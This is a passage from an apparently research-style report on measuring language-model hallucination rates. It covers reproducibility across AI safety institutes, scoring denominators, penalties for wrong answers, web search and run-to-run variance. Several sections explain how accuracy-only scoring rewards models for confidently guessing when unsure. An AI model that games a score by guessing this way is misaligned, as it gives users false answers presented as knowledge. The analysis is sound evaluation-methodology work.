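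The 0.9-point spread after debugging probably understates how much independent evaluators would disagree. An institute has a reason to look for bugs when its result stands out, but not when it matches the others, even if bugs are present. The 3.4-point spread before debugging is closer to what readers face when they compare rates from evaluators who never shared code. The institutes discussed preregistration, or settling the methods before anyone sees a result, which would limit this problem.

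The SQuAD 2.0 gap had a different cause. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the wording mattered, and the US spent extra time improving its prompt for this benchmark. The UK and Singapore prompts differed mainly in that Singapore's included four examples, and their scores differed by 4.2 points. The US and UK scores differed by 9.4 points, but the US prompt had step-by-step reasoning and more detailed instructions, so the results can't show which of the two helped. Differences in software may also have contributed.

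The 4.7 points are therefore a reasonable first estimate of how much evaluators disagree when each writes its own prompt, which is how most published hallucination rates are produced. They don't show how well institutes can carry out one written method, because the pilot had no common method. The pilot also had fewer than the five laboratories that IUPAC requires and tested only one model, so it couldn't show whether agreement depends on how error-prone the model is. Without published repeats, s_r can't be separated from s_L. Only the US ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, so its results can't be compared across institutes. On that benchmark, Llama did better in English than in any other language tested, and much better than in Yoruba or Swahili.

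### Languages and agents

The second exercise tested whether models' safeguards work in ten languages. The network published a summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), and *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, many of them designed to get a model to help with crimes, privacy violations or plagiarism. Singapore ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each response was relevant and harmless, and people who knew the language then reviewed its judgments.

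These results concern refusals of harmful requests, so they are relevant to the method of joint testing but provide almost no evidence about factuality. Reviewers noticed more hallucinated or garbled text in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, but they did not measure its rate.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan independently ran the Japanese test and Australia the Mandarin Chinese test, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. Only Singapore tested the other eight languages. It also repeated the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, judged the results consistent enough, and used a single run for the analysis.

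The human reviews had a similar gap. Each institute reviewed between one and three languages, usually with few reviewers and little cross-checking. If reviewers overruled the judge more often in Telugu than in French, the reason could be the judge, the language or the strictness of the reviewers. Two institutes would have had to review the same responses to tell which. Vij and colleagues also report that some reviewers changed their verdicts when they saw the same prompt again. The network concluded that graders need more detailed criteria.

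After learning from the pilot, the institutes agreed on all prompts in advance for a cybersecurity test in the same exercise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports that this saved time in the analysis. But only the UK ran the test, so there was no second result to show whether agreeing on prompts had also reduced disagreement between institutes.

The third exercise had nine participants and tested agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* summarises it, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods in detail. In the half led by Singapore, two models worked as agents in nine languages on tasks involving fraud or sensitive information. Two other models judged the full record of what each agent did, and human annotators then marked the same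 records as pass or fail.

One judge disagreed with the annotators on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. Seah and colleagues exclude tasks that the annotator could not assess and count only disagreements about pass or fail, so a judge and an annotator who fail an agent for different reasons still count as agreeing. The second judge's developer claims support only for English, which may explain part of its higher disagreement rate.

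These percentages are not error rates, since the annotators could be wrong too. They may also be too low, because the annotators could consult the judges' verdicts, and people who see a verdict first are more likely to agree with it. A blind review would have avoided this influence.

If annotators pass 40% of the tasks, a judge that disagrees with them on 23% of tasks could report a pass rate anywhere from 17% to 63%. It would report 40% if its disagreements in the two directions cancelled out. In this exercise they didn't fully cancel for most languages, because the judges were more lenient than the annotators. The exercise's figures don't carry over directly to factuality tests, because deciding whether an agent behaved safely over a long series of actions is a different task from comparing a short answer with a reference answer, and probably a harder one.

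The annotators also recorded the share of tasks in which the agent did not invent any details, such as a nonexistent tool. This is the third exercise's only direct measure of hallucination, though it covers invented details of a task and not false statements about the world.

In the other half, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open-weight models on cybersecurity tasks. They first ran a common baseline, with ten attempts per task and the same settings for randomness and length, to check that their set-ups matched. This baseline was close to ISO's basic design, since several institutes followed one method and repeated their measurements. But they were mainly interested in the settings, so each institute then varied different ones.

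Doubling the token limit produced almost no additional successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's accuracy and hardly affected the other's. Software faults in the test environment occurred in 13% to 40% of the tasks the agents failed, so some failures may have been due more to the environment than to the model. UK AISI lists the small number of models and limited statistical power among the weaknesses.

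After the pilot, the institutes mostly divided the work instead of duplicating it. This was a sensible use of small budgets and scarce language skills, and it let them cover many more languages and tasks. But they can measure between-laboratory variance only by duplicating work. The best public figures from these exercises for a test related to factuality are still the three SQuAD 2.0 scores from 2024.

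### Written protocols

An interlaboratory study needs a written method, and official guidance on AI testing has started to appear. On January 30, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31. The agency does not appear to have issued a final version since. The network's guide, which cites sources as recent as May 2026, still lists AI 800-2 as an initial public draft, and NIST is now seeking comments on a newer draft about another kind of evaluation.

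NIST's draft best practices, which are voluntary, cover choosing a benchmark, running the test and reporting the results. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), they advise evaluators to write down what they are trying to measure, publish confidence intervals or standard errors, and limit their claims to what the benchmark covers.

The draft's treatment of uncertainty may be too narrow for readers of hallucination rates. In passages quoted by Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft names two sources of variation, the randomness of the model's responses and the choice of questions. It acknowledges that prompt format and other conditions may add more variation, which the statistical analysis may not cover. An evaluator could follow this advice and still publish a margin of error of 0.5 points when another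 evaluator's result is 5 points away, as happened in the pilot.

The Princeton researchers, who had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to have evaluators reword prompts and vary the test environment. These changes would make the margins of error more realistic, but the margins would still cover only variation within one evaluator's set-up and leave out its bias, B. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST proposes statistical models for the uncertainty of benchmark scores.

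*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft and is meant for outside evaluators. NIST hosted the network in San Diego in December 2025 and reports that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of its own efforts, including the draft (NIST, 2026). Agreement between the two documents therefore shows that the institutes are working together, but it isn't independent confirmation that the practices are right.

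Much of the network's advice seems to draw on lessons from the pilot. It recommends that evaluators keep full logs of the model and the judge, and record the model version, the company serving the model, the exact code version and all settings. It also recommends checking the judge against human verdicts on a representative sample, and starting with small runs to catch bugs. The network warns that companies can serve the same model differently enough to affect what it can do, and that responses can vary even at temperature zero.

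Two pieces of its advice could make disagreement between evaluators harder to measure. The first is to check early results against the developer's scores or other published ones and to investigate large discrepancies. This would have caught Singapore's parsing problem. But evaluators who debug until they match a published number are no longer independent of it, and their later agreement is weaker evidence that the number is right. Recording the first result before comparing it with any other would preserve the evidence. The second is the network's suggestion to use a set of two to five questions for early exploration. If evaluators also use that set to check their results against published scores, the check will be crude.

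The second is to tune prompts on 70% to 80% of the questions and report results only on the rest. This prevents evaluators from fitting their prompts to the questions they report on, but it leaves fewer questions for the final score. With a quarter of GSM8K's problems, the standard error of a score of 96% would roughly double, from 0.5 to 1.1 points. Evaluators who split the questions differently would also be reporting on different questions, so an interlaboratory protocol would have to specify one shared split.

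The European Union has gone beyond voluntary guidance for some tests. Developers who sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to certain safety measures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility and internal and external validity. That chapter concerns severe, large-scale risks from the most advanced models, so it does not cover an ordinary hallucination leaderboard run by an outside firm. The requirement could still help indirectly if developers get used to documenting tests well enough for others to repeat them.

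### The objection to one fixed protocol

The network's guide recommends that scoring always be the same, but not that every evaluator always use the same prompt. A shared prompt would be the obvious remedy for the SQuAD 2.0 gap. The main argument against requiring one in every case is that a prompt that suits one model may not suit another, and a poor result with an unsuitable prompt shows little about what the model can do, a problem evaluators call under-elicitation.

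The joint exercises support the concern that evaluators could agree closely with one another and still be unfair to a model, because a shared prompt or setting, like a shared judge, affects all their results. If the UK's plain prompt had been the standard, Llama's score on SQuAD 2.0 would have been 9.4 points lower than with the US prompt, and a weaker model that handled plain prompts well could have ranked above it. A fixed high temperature would have penalised one of the cybersecurity agents and not the other.

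When each evaluator tunes its own prompt, the score depends on how much time and skill the evaluator puts in, which adds to the differences between evaluators. Tuning also gives developers an advantage when they publish their own results, because they know their own models best.

The right choice depends on what is being measured. To find the lowest hallucination rate a model can achieve, evaluators have to tune the prompt. To estimate how often ordinary users get false answers, they should use a plain prompt, which is closer to what those users type, and a model that needs expert prompting to avoid inventing things should score worse. Chemists treat quantities such as dietary fibre similarly, letting the test method define what counts. For hallucination rates, the plain prompt seems the better default because most readers want to know about ordinary use.

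Evaluators can also standardize the amount of tuning instead of the prompt, for example by allowing every model the same number of attempts on the same practice questions. Or they can publish results for several prompts. The institutes tried this in the pilot and found that a distribution of scores described Llama's abilities more fully than a single score.

### Records that others can check

Most evaluators will never take part in a joint test, so the only way to compare their results is through what they publish. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for test results and a public database of them. Each record has fields for who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings, and how to interpret the score. It can also include the individual responses. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, covering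 2,273 benchmarks.

To show why the format is needed, the group cites published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The evaluators had used different software to run and grade the test. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the gap between nominally identical tests at up to 20 points. The database keeps both LLaMA scores and shows that the software differed.

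It also shows how little evaluators usually disclose. In 98% of the results, the company or system that served the model is missing or marked as unknown. Averaged over the 31 reporting formats, only 23% of results include the temperature and only 23% include the token limit, which is one of the two settings behind the GSM8K gap. A common format cannot supply details that nobody recorded, and Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records to avoid losing existing results. This is practical, but it leaves many scores impossible to explain.

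They also tried to reproduce older results from HELM, a public collection of tests from Stanford University. They reran three models on 14 of its benchmarks on their own computers and compared the scores question by question. They could not compare one benchmark because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, so the same procedure selected different questions. In ISO's terms, the two laboratories had followed the same method on different samples. On another benchmark, the official records for one model contained only empty responses, all scored zero, while the new run produced real ones.

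The result most relevant to factuality comes from WikiFact, which tests how well models recall facts. The old and new scores agreed on about 92% of questions, which Batzner and colleagues consider consistent with randomness in the models' responses. Overall accuracy could be unchanged even though about 8% of questions got a different result, provided as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. It would shift by about 8 points if all the changes went one way.

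Only question-by-question records can reveal this, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely publish them, including each question, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. To show that this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, a repository of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. They argue mainly that an average score hides faulty questions and gives no evidence that a benchmark measures what its name suggests.

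The pilot shows what such data could add to comparisons between evaluators. After debugging, the US and UK scores on GSM8K still differed by 1.6 points, or about 21 problems. The model failed roughly 47 problems in the US test and 69 in the UK test, but the published averages don't show how many problems it failed in both. If all 47 were also among the UK's 69, the tests disagreed on only about 21 problems, always in the same direction, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If the model failed no problem in both tests, they disagreed on about 116, and chance could just barely explain a net difference of 21.

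One objection to publishing everything is contamination. Developers may train their models on published questions, deliberately or not, and the models then score better than they would on new ones. The network's guide recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason. The call for item-level releases describes contamination and the extra work for evaluators as manageable, and compares both with the harm from decisions based on poorly checked tests.

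To allow comparisons between evaluators, it would often be enough for them to publish a code number and a score for each question while keeping the text private. Readers could then do the GSM8K calculation above and split a question's variance into within-evaluator and between-evaluator parts. But these data would not reveal a parsing error like Singapore's, which the institutes found only because they could read one another's transcripts. Evaluators with private questions could share such transcripts in confidence, as the three institutes did with their logs.

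## Scoring rules and denominators

The choice of denominator alone moved GPT-4o's hallucination rate on HalluLens from 45% to about 91%. Closed-book tests use three denominators. Suppose a model answers a share c of the questions correctly, answers a share i incorrectly and abstains on a share a, and leave partial answers aside for now. The three rates are:

- wrong answers over all questions: i
- wrong answers over attempted questions: i / (c + i)
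- wrong answers over all responses that were not correct: i / (i + a), or i / (1 − c)

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The first three rows of the table are OpenAI's figures, and the last three follow from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
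| Wrong / all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong / attempted questions | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong / responses that were not correct | 33% | 99% |

OpenAI defines the hallucination rate as the share of all questions answered incorrectly, which gives 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. From the same responses, HalluLens would report 54% and Artificial Analysis 33%. The rate for o4-mini is about three times as high as gpt-5-thinking-mini's under the OpenAI and Artificial Analysis measures, but only 1.4 times as high under HalluLens.

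The rate over all questions shows how many false answers to expect per hundred questions. The rate over attempted questions helps users decide whether to trust an answer the model has just given. The Artificial Analysis rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, among the questions it doesn't get right. Leaving partial answers aside again, readers can convert any one of these rates into the other two only if the evaluator also publishes accuracy.

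The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. In *AA-Omniscience*, the paper that introduced Artificial Analysis's benchmark, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) report that Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%, so about 22% of all its responses were wrong. Grok 4 got 39% right and had a hallucination rate of 64%, so about 39% of its responses were wrong. Haiku did better on hallucination rate and on the share of all responses that were wrong, but Grok 4 did better on the questions each model attempted, getting about 50% wrong to Haiku's 58%.

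Changes in the test or the model also affect the rate differently depending on the denominator. If an evaluator doubled the size of SimpleQA by adding easy questions that every model gets right, o4-mini's rate over all questions would fall from 75% to about 38%, and its rate over attempted questions would fall by about as much. The Artificial Analysis rate would stay at 99% because it excludes correct answers. That is an advantage when tests contain different numbers of easy questions.

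A drawback of the same property is that the Artificial Analysis rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose gpt-5-thinking-mini learned the answers to some questions on which it used to abstain, so that it got 32% right and abstained on 42%, with no new mistakes. Its Artificial Analysis rate would rise from 33% to 38%. Its rate over attempted questions would fall from 54% to 45%, which seems a fairer description of the change.

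### Leading on accuracy, trailing on hallucinations

Guessing when unsure raises a model's accuracy, because some guesses are right, but it also adds errors. A model can therefore lead a benchmark on accuracy and do badly on hallucinations. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1, at 68%. Its net score, which Artificial Analysis calculates as the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Dividing that by the 32% it did not answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of about 69%.

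Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and the highest net score, 54. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest. Out of every hundred questions, Fable answered about nine more correctly, some perhaps by guessing, but also gave about 17 more false answers.

An earlier version of the benchmark showed the same pattern. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 led on accuracy with 57% and had a net score of 20. This implies a hallucination rate of about 86%. At the other extreme, Artificial Analysis once listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model that small can't store much information about law or medicine, so its low rate almost certainly came from declining to answer nearly every question.

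A model can become more accurate and hallucinate less at the same time. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was 4 points higher. On OpenAI's internal benchmark, the hallucination rates were 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. Both evaluators found that Astra hallucinates much less than Sol, but Artificial Analysis's rates were 7 to 12 times as high as OpenAI's.

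The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, is meant to combine knowledge and restraint. A model that abstained from every question would score 0, which they acknowledge would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. They consider this a rare problem in practice, since even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in the firm's overall ranking of models, and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The hallucination rate's denominator is still a drawback. If a model with Fable 5.1's results answered one more question in every hundred correctly and made the same number of mistakes, it would gain 0.1 points for accuracy and lose about 0.1 points for its higher hallucination rate.

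### How much a wrong answer should cost

OpenAI argues that ordinary accuracy scores encourage models to guess when they don't know the answer. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, but it earns nothing if it says it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) generalize this argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, some guess always has a positive expected score, so abstaining is never the best strategy.

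If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and no answer earns 0, a model with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average by guessing. This average is positive only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 1, as in the net score, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

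A small penalty for wrong answers is enough to change which of the two small OpenAI models scores higher. With no penalty, o4-mini leads 24 to 22. The two tie at a penalty of about 0.04 per wrong answer, so o4-mini is the better model only if one right answer does at least as much good as about 25 wrong answers do harm.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. The model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, their scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, but accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%. Both rates also fell, to varying degrees, for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so a developer who judged by accuracy alone would have rejected the method for all four models.

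Their remedy is an *open rubric*, which means telling the model in the prompt how the evaluator will score it. They ran GPT-5-mini on the questions alone, then again with a statement that only correct answers earn credit, so it should guess if unsure. Abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. By the Artificial Analysis formula, the hallucination rate rose from 25% to 98%. Accuracy rose by only 5.8 points, so roughly one in ten of the extra guesses was right, which suggests that abstaining had been sensible.

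What an evaluator measures depends on the prompt as well as the scoring formula. Jackson and colleagues tell models to answer only if they are confident, and a rate obtained with that instruction is a different quantity from one obtained with the question alone.

Assuming that "gpt-5-thinking-mini" and "GPT-5-mini" are the same model, OpenAI's published figures can be compared with the new run on the plain questions. Accuracy was 22% in OpenAI's figures and 16% in the new run, a gap far too large to be chance with so many questions. The error rate over all questions was 26% and 21% respectively, and the Artificial Analysis rate was 33% and 25%. The error rate over attempted questions differed less, at 54% and 57%. One pair of results is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that how often a model answers varies more between set-ups than how reliable its answers are.

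### Responses that fit no category

*The Scoring Problem in Multi-Model LLM Benchmarks*, a 2026 preprint, examines how to score responses that can't simply be marked right or wrong. It distinguishes abstentions, where the model doesn't know the answer, from policy refusals, where the model declines because of its developer's rules, and from ambiguous responses, which the judge could not classify. The researchers put 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, to five models and collected 3,950 responses. The overall hallucination rate ranged from 8.9% to 31.3%, depending on the scoring rule.

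The hallucination rate is 8.9% if no ambiguous responses count as hallucinations and 31.3% if all of them do. The 22.4-point gap is exactly the share of responses that the main judge found ambiguous, so the whole range seems to come from how evaluators count these responses. Excluding them from both the numerator and the denominator would give about 11.5%. Abstentions and refusals appear to contribute little or nothing to the headline range, although the preprint lists them as causes alongside ambiguous responses.

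Three annotators then read 100 of the ambiguous responses and found that 77% were hallucinations. Adding 77% of the ambiguous share to the 8.9% gives 26.1%, which the preprint presents as the ground-truth rate. The small sample size is a secondary weakness. If the 100 responses had been a simple random sample, the margin of error on the 77% would be about 8 points, and the overall rate would lie between roughly 24% and 28%.

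A bigger problem is that this correction covers only the ambiguous responses. The judge passed about 69% of all responses outright. If it was wrong about one in twenty of those, the true rate would be more than 3 points higher, though any correct responses it flagged by mistake would lower the rate. The 26.1% is a much better estimate than either extreme, but "ground truth" is too strong a term for it. The sample is also too small to correct the rates for individual models. If the researchers divided it evenly, each model had 20 responses, with a margin of error of about 18 points.

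The scoring rule matters most for individual models. The first judge labeled 34% of Llama 70B's responses ambiguous but only 12.5% of Claude Sonnet's, so counting ambiguous responses as hallucinations would widen the gap between the two models by more than 21 points. Across two judges and three scoring rules, Llama's hallucination rate ranged from 9.8% to 43.8% and GPT-4o's from 7.2% to 27.8%. The ranking of the five models changed five times across the six combinations of judge and rule. The second judge, a Claude model, labeled only 13.7% of responses ambiguous, so the effect of a scoring rule depends on the judge.

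Partial credit raises a similar problem. One AA-Omniscience question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. Jackson and colleagues count "28.0" as wrong but "25" as partially correct. Partially correct answers count in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not the numerator, so grading an answer as partially correct instead of wrong lowers the rate.

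Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, 20 wrong and 10 partially right, and abstains on 20. Its hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it didn't get fully right, is 20/50, or 40%. If the evaluator counted partial answers as wrong, the rate would be 30/50, or 60%. Counting them as correct is more lenient, but it would also raise the rate, to 20/40, or 50%, because it would shrink the denominator.

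### Claims, responses and conversations

With long answers, evaluators also have to choose what to count. For law, research and medicine, HalluHard divides the number of hallucinated claims by the number of extracted claims that could be verified. For programming, it divides the number of responses with at least one hallucination by the total number of responses, because a function call that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the same answer. A programming response counts as hallucinated if it tries to install or import something that doesn't exist, or calls a nonexistent function.

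The headline rate is the plain average of the four subjects, so it mixes three per-claim rates with one per-response rate. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had 33.0% in law, 29.6% in research, 29.2% in medicine and 29.0% in programming, for an average of 30.2%. These rates are similar but describe different levels of reliability. If errors were independent and each response contained only the five claims the team samples, about 83% of the research responses would include at least one hallucination. Under the same assumptions, counting by response in every subject would raise the average from 30% to about 70%. The actual figure could be lower because errors cluster, or higher because responses often contain more than five claims.

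Counting whole conversations would give an even higher rate. In programming, where each conversation has three responses, a 29% hallucination rate per response would mean that about 64% of conversations contain at least one hallucination, if errors were independent. The rate per conversation may be the most relevant one for someone who works with a model for an hour and then uses the result.

Evaluators can divide the same text into claims of different sizes, which changes the measured error rate. HalluHard fails a whole claim if any part of it lacks support. If a sentence gives a court case's year, judge and outcome, and only the judge is wrong, an evaluator who treats the sentence as one claim records an error rate of 100%, while one who splits it into three records 33%.

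In law, the denominator also excludes hedges, expressions of uncertainty and any statement the model doesn't support with a citation, because the team's instructions are to skip them. An abstention does not count as a hallucination, so the rate resembles the one over attempted questions. A false statement without a citation would not be counted, so a model that ignores the instruction to cite its sources could look more accurate than it is.

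### With and without web search

Whether a model may search the web is part of what the test measures. In detailed results, Fan and colleagues report these averages:

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |

GPT-5.2 hallucinated less than Opus without search but more with it. The team gives a rounded rate of about 30% for both models with search, which understates GPT-5.2's rate by 8 points.

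Search helped the models find sources much more than it helped them describe those sources accurately. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a false or incorrect reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share whose content the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus, the share of unsupported claims fell much further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Fan and colleagues think Opus may have improved more because it cites more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cites more research papers. If so, part of Opus's advantage comes from choosing sources that are easier to read rather than from understanding research better.

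The effect of search also depends on the questions. Without search, GPT-5 answered about 49% of SimpleQA questions correctly in the run by Kalai and colleagues, while Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5 Thinking with search. An estimated 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, so a score of 95.1% leaves almost no room for improvement. With search, the test measures whether a model can look up an easily found fact, and is no longer a good measure of what the model knows or whether it recognises the limits of its knowledge.

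Some models cannot be compared on equal terms. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge could not open the links it returned, and they did not test open-weight models with search because those models' interfaces had no built-in search. If a leaderboard mixes models with and without search, its rankings will partly reflect the services provided with the models.

### One standard measure or several

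Jackson and colleagues chose the net score because they wanted a single score that captures hallucination properly. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) proposes a more elaborate score for the same purpose, using the probability a model assigns to every available answer. If two models pick the same wrong option, one with 95% confidence and the other with 40%, ordinary scoring treats them alike. The proposed score penalizes confident errors and treats abstention as an expression of uncertainty. On half of the 12 benchmarks adapted for it, all six tested models scored below zero. The method suits tests with a fixed list of options, but is harder to apply to free text or to hosted models whose developers don't reveal the probabilities.

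A single score is practical because buyers want a ranking and developers work to improve whatever number gets the most attention. OpenAI argues that a few separate hallucination tests won't change much while hundreds of popular benchmarks reward guessing, so the main scores have to penalise errors. This is a strong argument about incentives, but it doesn't show how large the penalty should be.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that one penalty for wrong answers could suit every use, because inventing an elevator's capacity limit could kill someone, while inventing an acronym's meaning is only a nuisance. They therefore propose testing each model at several stated penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four leading models they tested scored below zero without the consistency check, so a model that never answered would have scored higher. Ranking them below such a model might be right for questions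 about elevators, but it would be absurd for a pub quiz. The researchers also concede that stating the penalty makes a test less realistic, because ordinary users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers.

Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%, so it takes two of the three percentages to describe a model's results completely. A net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 0 both for a model that gets half the questions right and half wrong and for one that never answers. A combined score is useful for ranking models once someone has decided how much errors matter, but it is a poor choice for checking whether two evaluators agree. Their net scores could match even if one found twice as many wrong answers as the other.

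Comparisons between evaluators therefore work better with several precisely named quantities. A usable name might be "wrong answers per attempted question on SimpleQA, without search and without instructions about guessing", which is clumsy but leaves much less room for two evaluators to measure different things. Evaluators don't have to agree on a single quantity if they publish the numbers of correct, partial, wrong, abstained and ambiguous responses, because readers can then apply any denominator or penalty they like. OpenAI published nearly all of these numbers for its two small models.

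## Repeated runs and reworded prompts

Evaluators who use the same questions, judge and scoring rule can still get different counts, because the model under test may not answer the same way twice. Some answers change when an evaluator sends the same prompt again, and more change when the evaluator rewords it. An instruction about guessing can change the hallucination rate much more.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

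A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model asked who relieved General MacArthur gives "Truman" a probability of 60% and "Ridgway" 40%. At 0.6, the probabilities become about 66% and 34%. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

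Artificial Analysis tests reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6 and other models at 0, unless the developer recommends another value. Reasoning models' scores on its leaderboards are therefore likely to vary more from run to run than other models' scores.

Greedy decoding doesn't remove all the variation. Computers round their results as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different total. The order may differ between chips and software versions. It can also change on a single server, because the server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect how it divides up the work. These differences are tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token.

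Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, repeated greedy runs with the same wording on four models and found that between 0.2% and 4.9% of cases switched between correct and incorrect. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) describes a smaller check of 18 test cases on a local server. The model gave identical answers when the researchers repeated a request, even after they reloaded the model, but they could not reproduce older stored responses. Evaluators who get the same answers twice in a short period therefore can't assume that anyone will get them again months later.

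Hosted services can add variation by sending some requests to a smaller or faster model, or to servers that already run a newer version, under the same product name. Repeated runs then measure a mixture of models. Evaluators can reduce this variation by requesting a fixed version through the developer's programming interface, if one is available. However, that version may differ from the one people use in the chat app.

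### How precise a rate is

The standard error of a rate describes how much it would typically vary by chance:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the rate and n is the number of responses in its denominator. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the rate.

AA-Omniscience v1.1 has 3,000 questions. If a model answers 65% of them correctly, the remaining 1,050 responses form the denominator of the Artificial Analysis hallucination rate. If half of those are wrong answers, the published rate would be 50%, with a standard error of √(0.25/1,050), or 1.5 points, and a 95% interval of about 47% to 53%.

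This denominator shrinks as models improve. If a model answered 90% of the 3,000 questions correctly, only 300 responses would remain, and a hallucination rate of 50% would have an interval of nearly 6 points either way. The most knowledgeable models can therefore have the least precise hallucination rates, even though every model answers the same questions.

The formula treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool, so two runs on the same questions should agree more closely than it predicts. If a share d of the questions gets a different verdict in the second run, and changes are equally likely in either direction, the error rates over all questions will typically differ by about √(d/n). In one of the tests by Faghih and colleagues, a small open-weight model, Qwen-3 8B, changed between correct and incorrect on 6.6% of repeated answers at a temperature of 0.7. With 3,000 questions,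 that rate would produce a typical difference of 0.5 points, and 95% of differences would be below 0.9 points, which is an estimate of ISO's repeatability limit for such a test.

The same reasoning applies to the brief change in GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate at launch, from 4.2% to 2% and back. If both figures came from the same items, at most 6.2% of the items could have changed verdict, and only if Astra failed no item in both runs. Even then, a drop of 2.2 points would be within ordinary noise only if the test had fewer than about 500 items. OpenAI hasn't published the number of items, so its explanation remains possible, but it would require a small test or a change in something besides the run.

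Leading evaluators run their tests between one and five times. Artificial Analysis runs the 3,000 questions of AA-Omniscience and the 1,000 expert-level questions of HLE-Diamond only once. It makes three attempts at each task in several coding tests and five in GDP.pdf, which has only 100 tasks. Bang and colleagues average three runs for HalluLens. Repeating small tests more often makes sense because a few changed answers have a larger effect on their scores. But even a large test has to be run more than once to provide direct evidence of how much its results vary between runs.

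### Tests built on repetition

Some newer tests include repeated runs in their scoring. For *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual set of short factual questions, researchers collected up to 32 responses per question and calculated two scores. One counts a question as correct if any response is right, and the other only if all of them are. The gap between the scores widens with more responses, which the researchers interpret as a sign of unstable answers.

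The gap between answering correctly at least once and answering correctly every time grows with the number of attempts. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time will almost certainly get it right at least once in 32 attempts, but has only about a 19% chance of getting it right all 32 times. A claim that a model is "consistently correct" therefore means little unless the evaluator states how many attempts the model had to get right.

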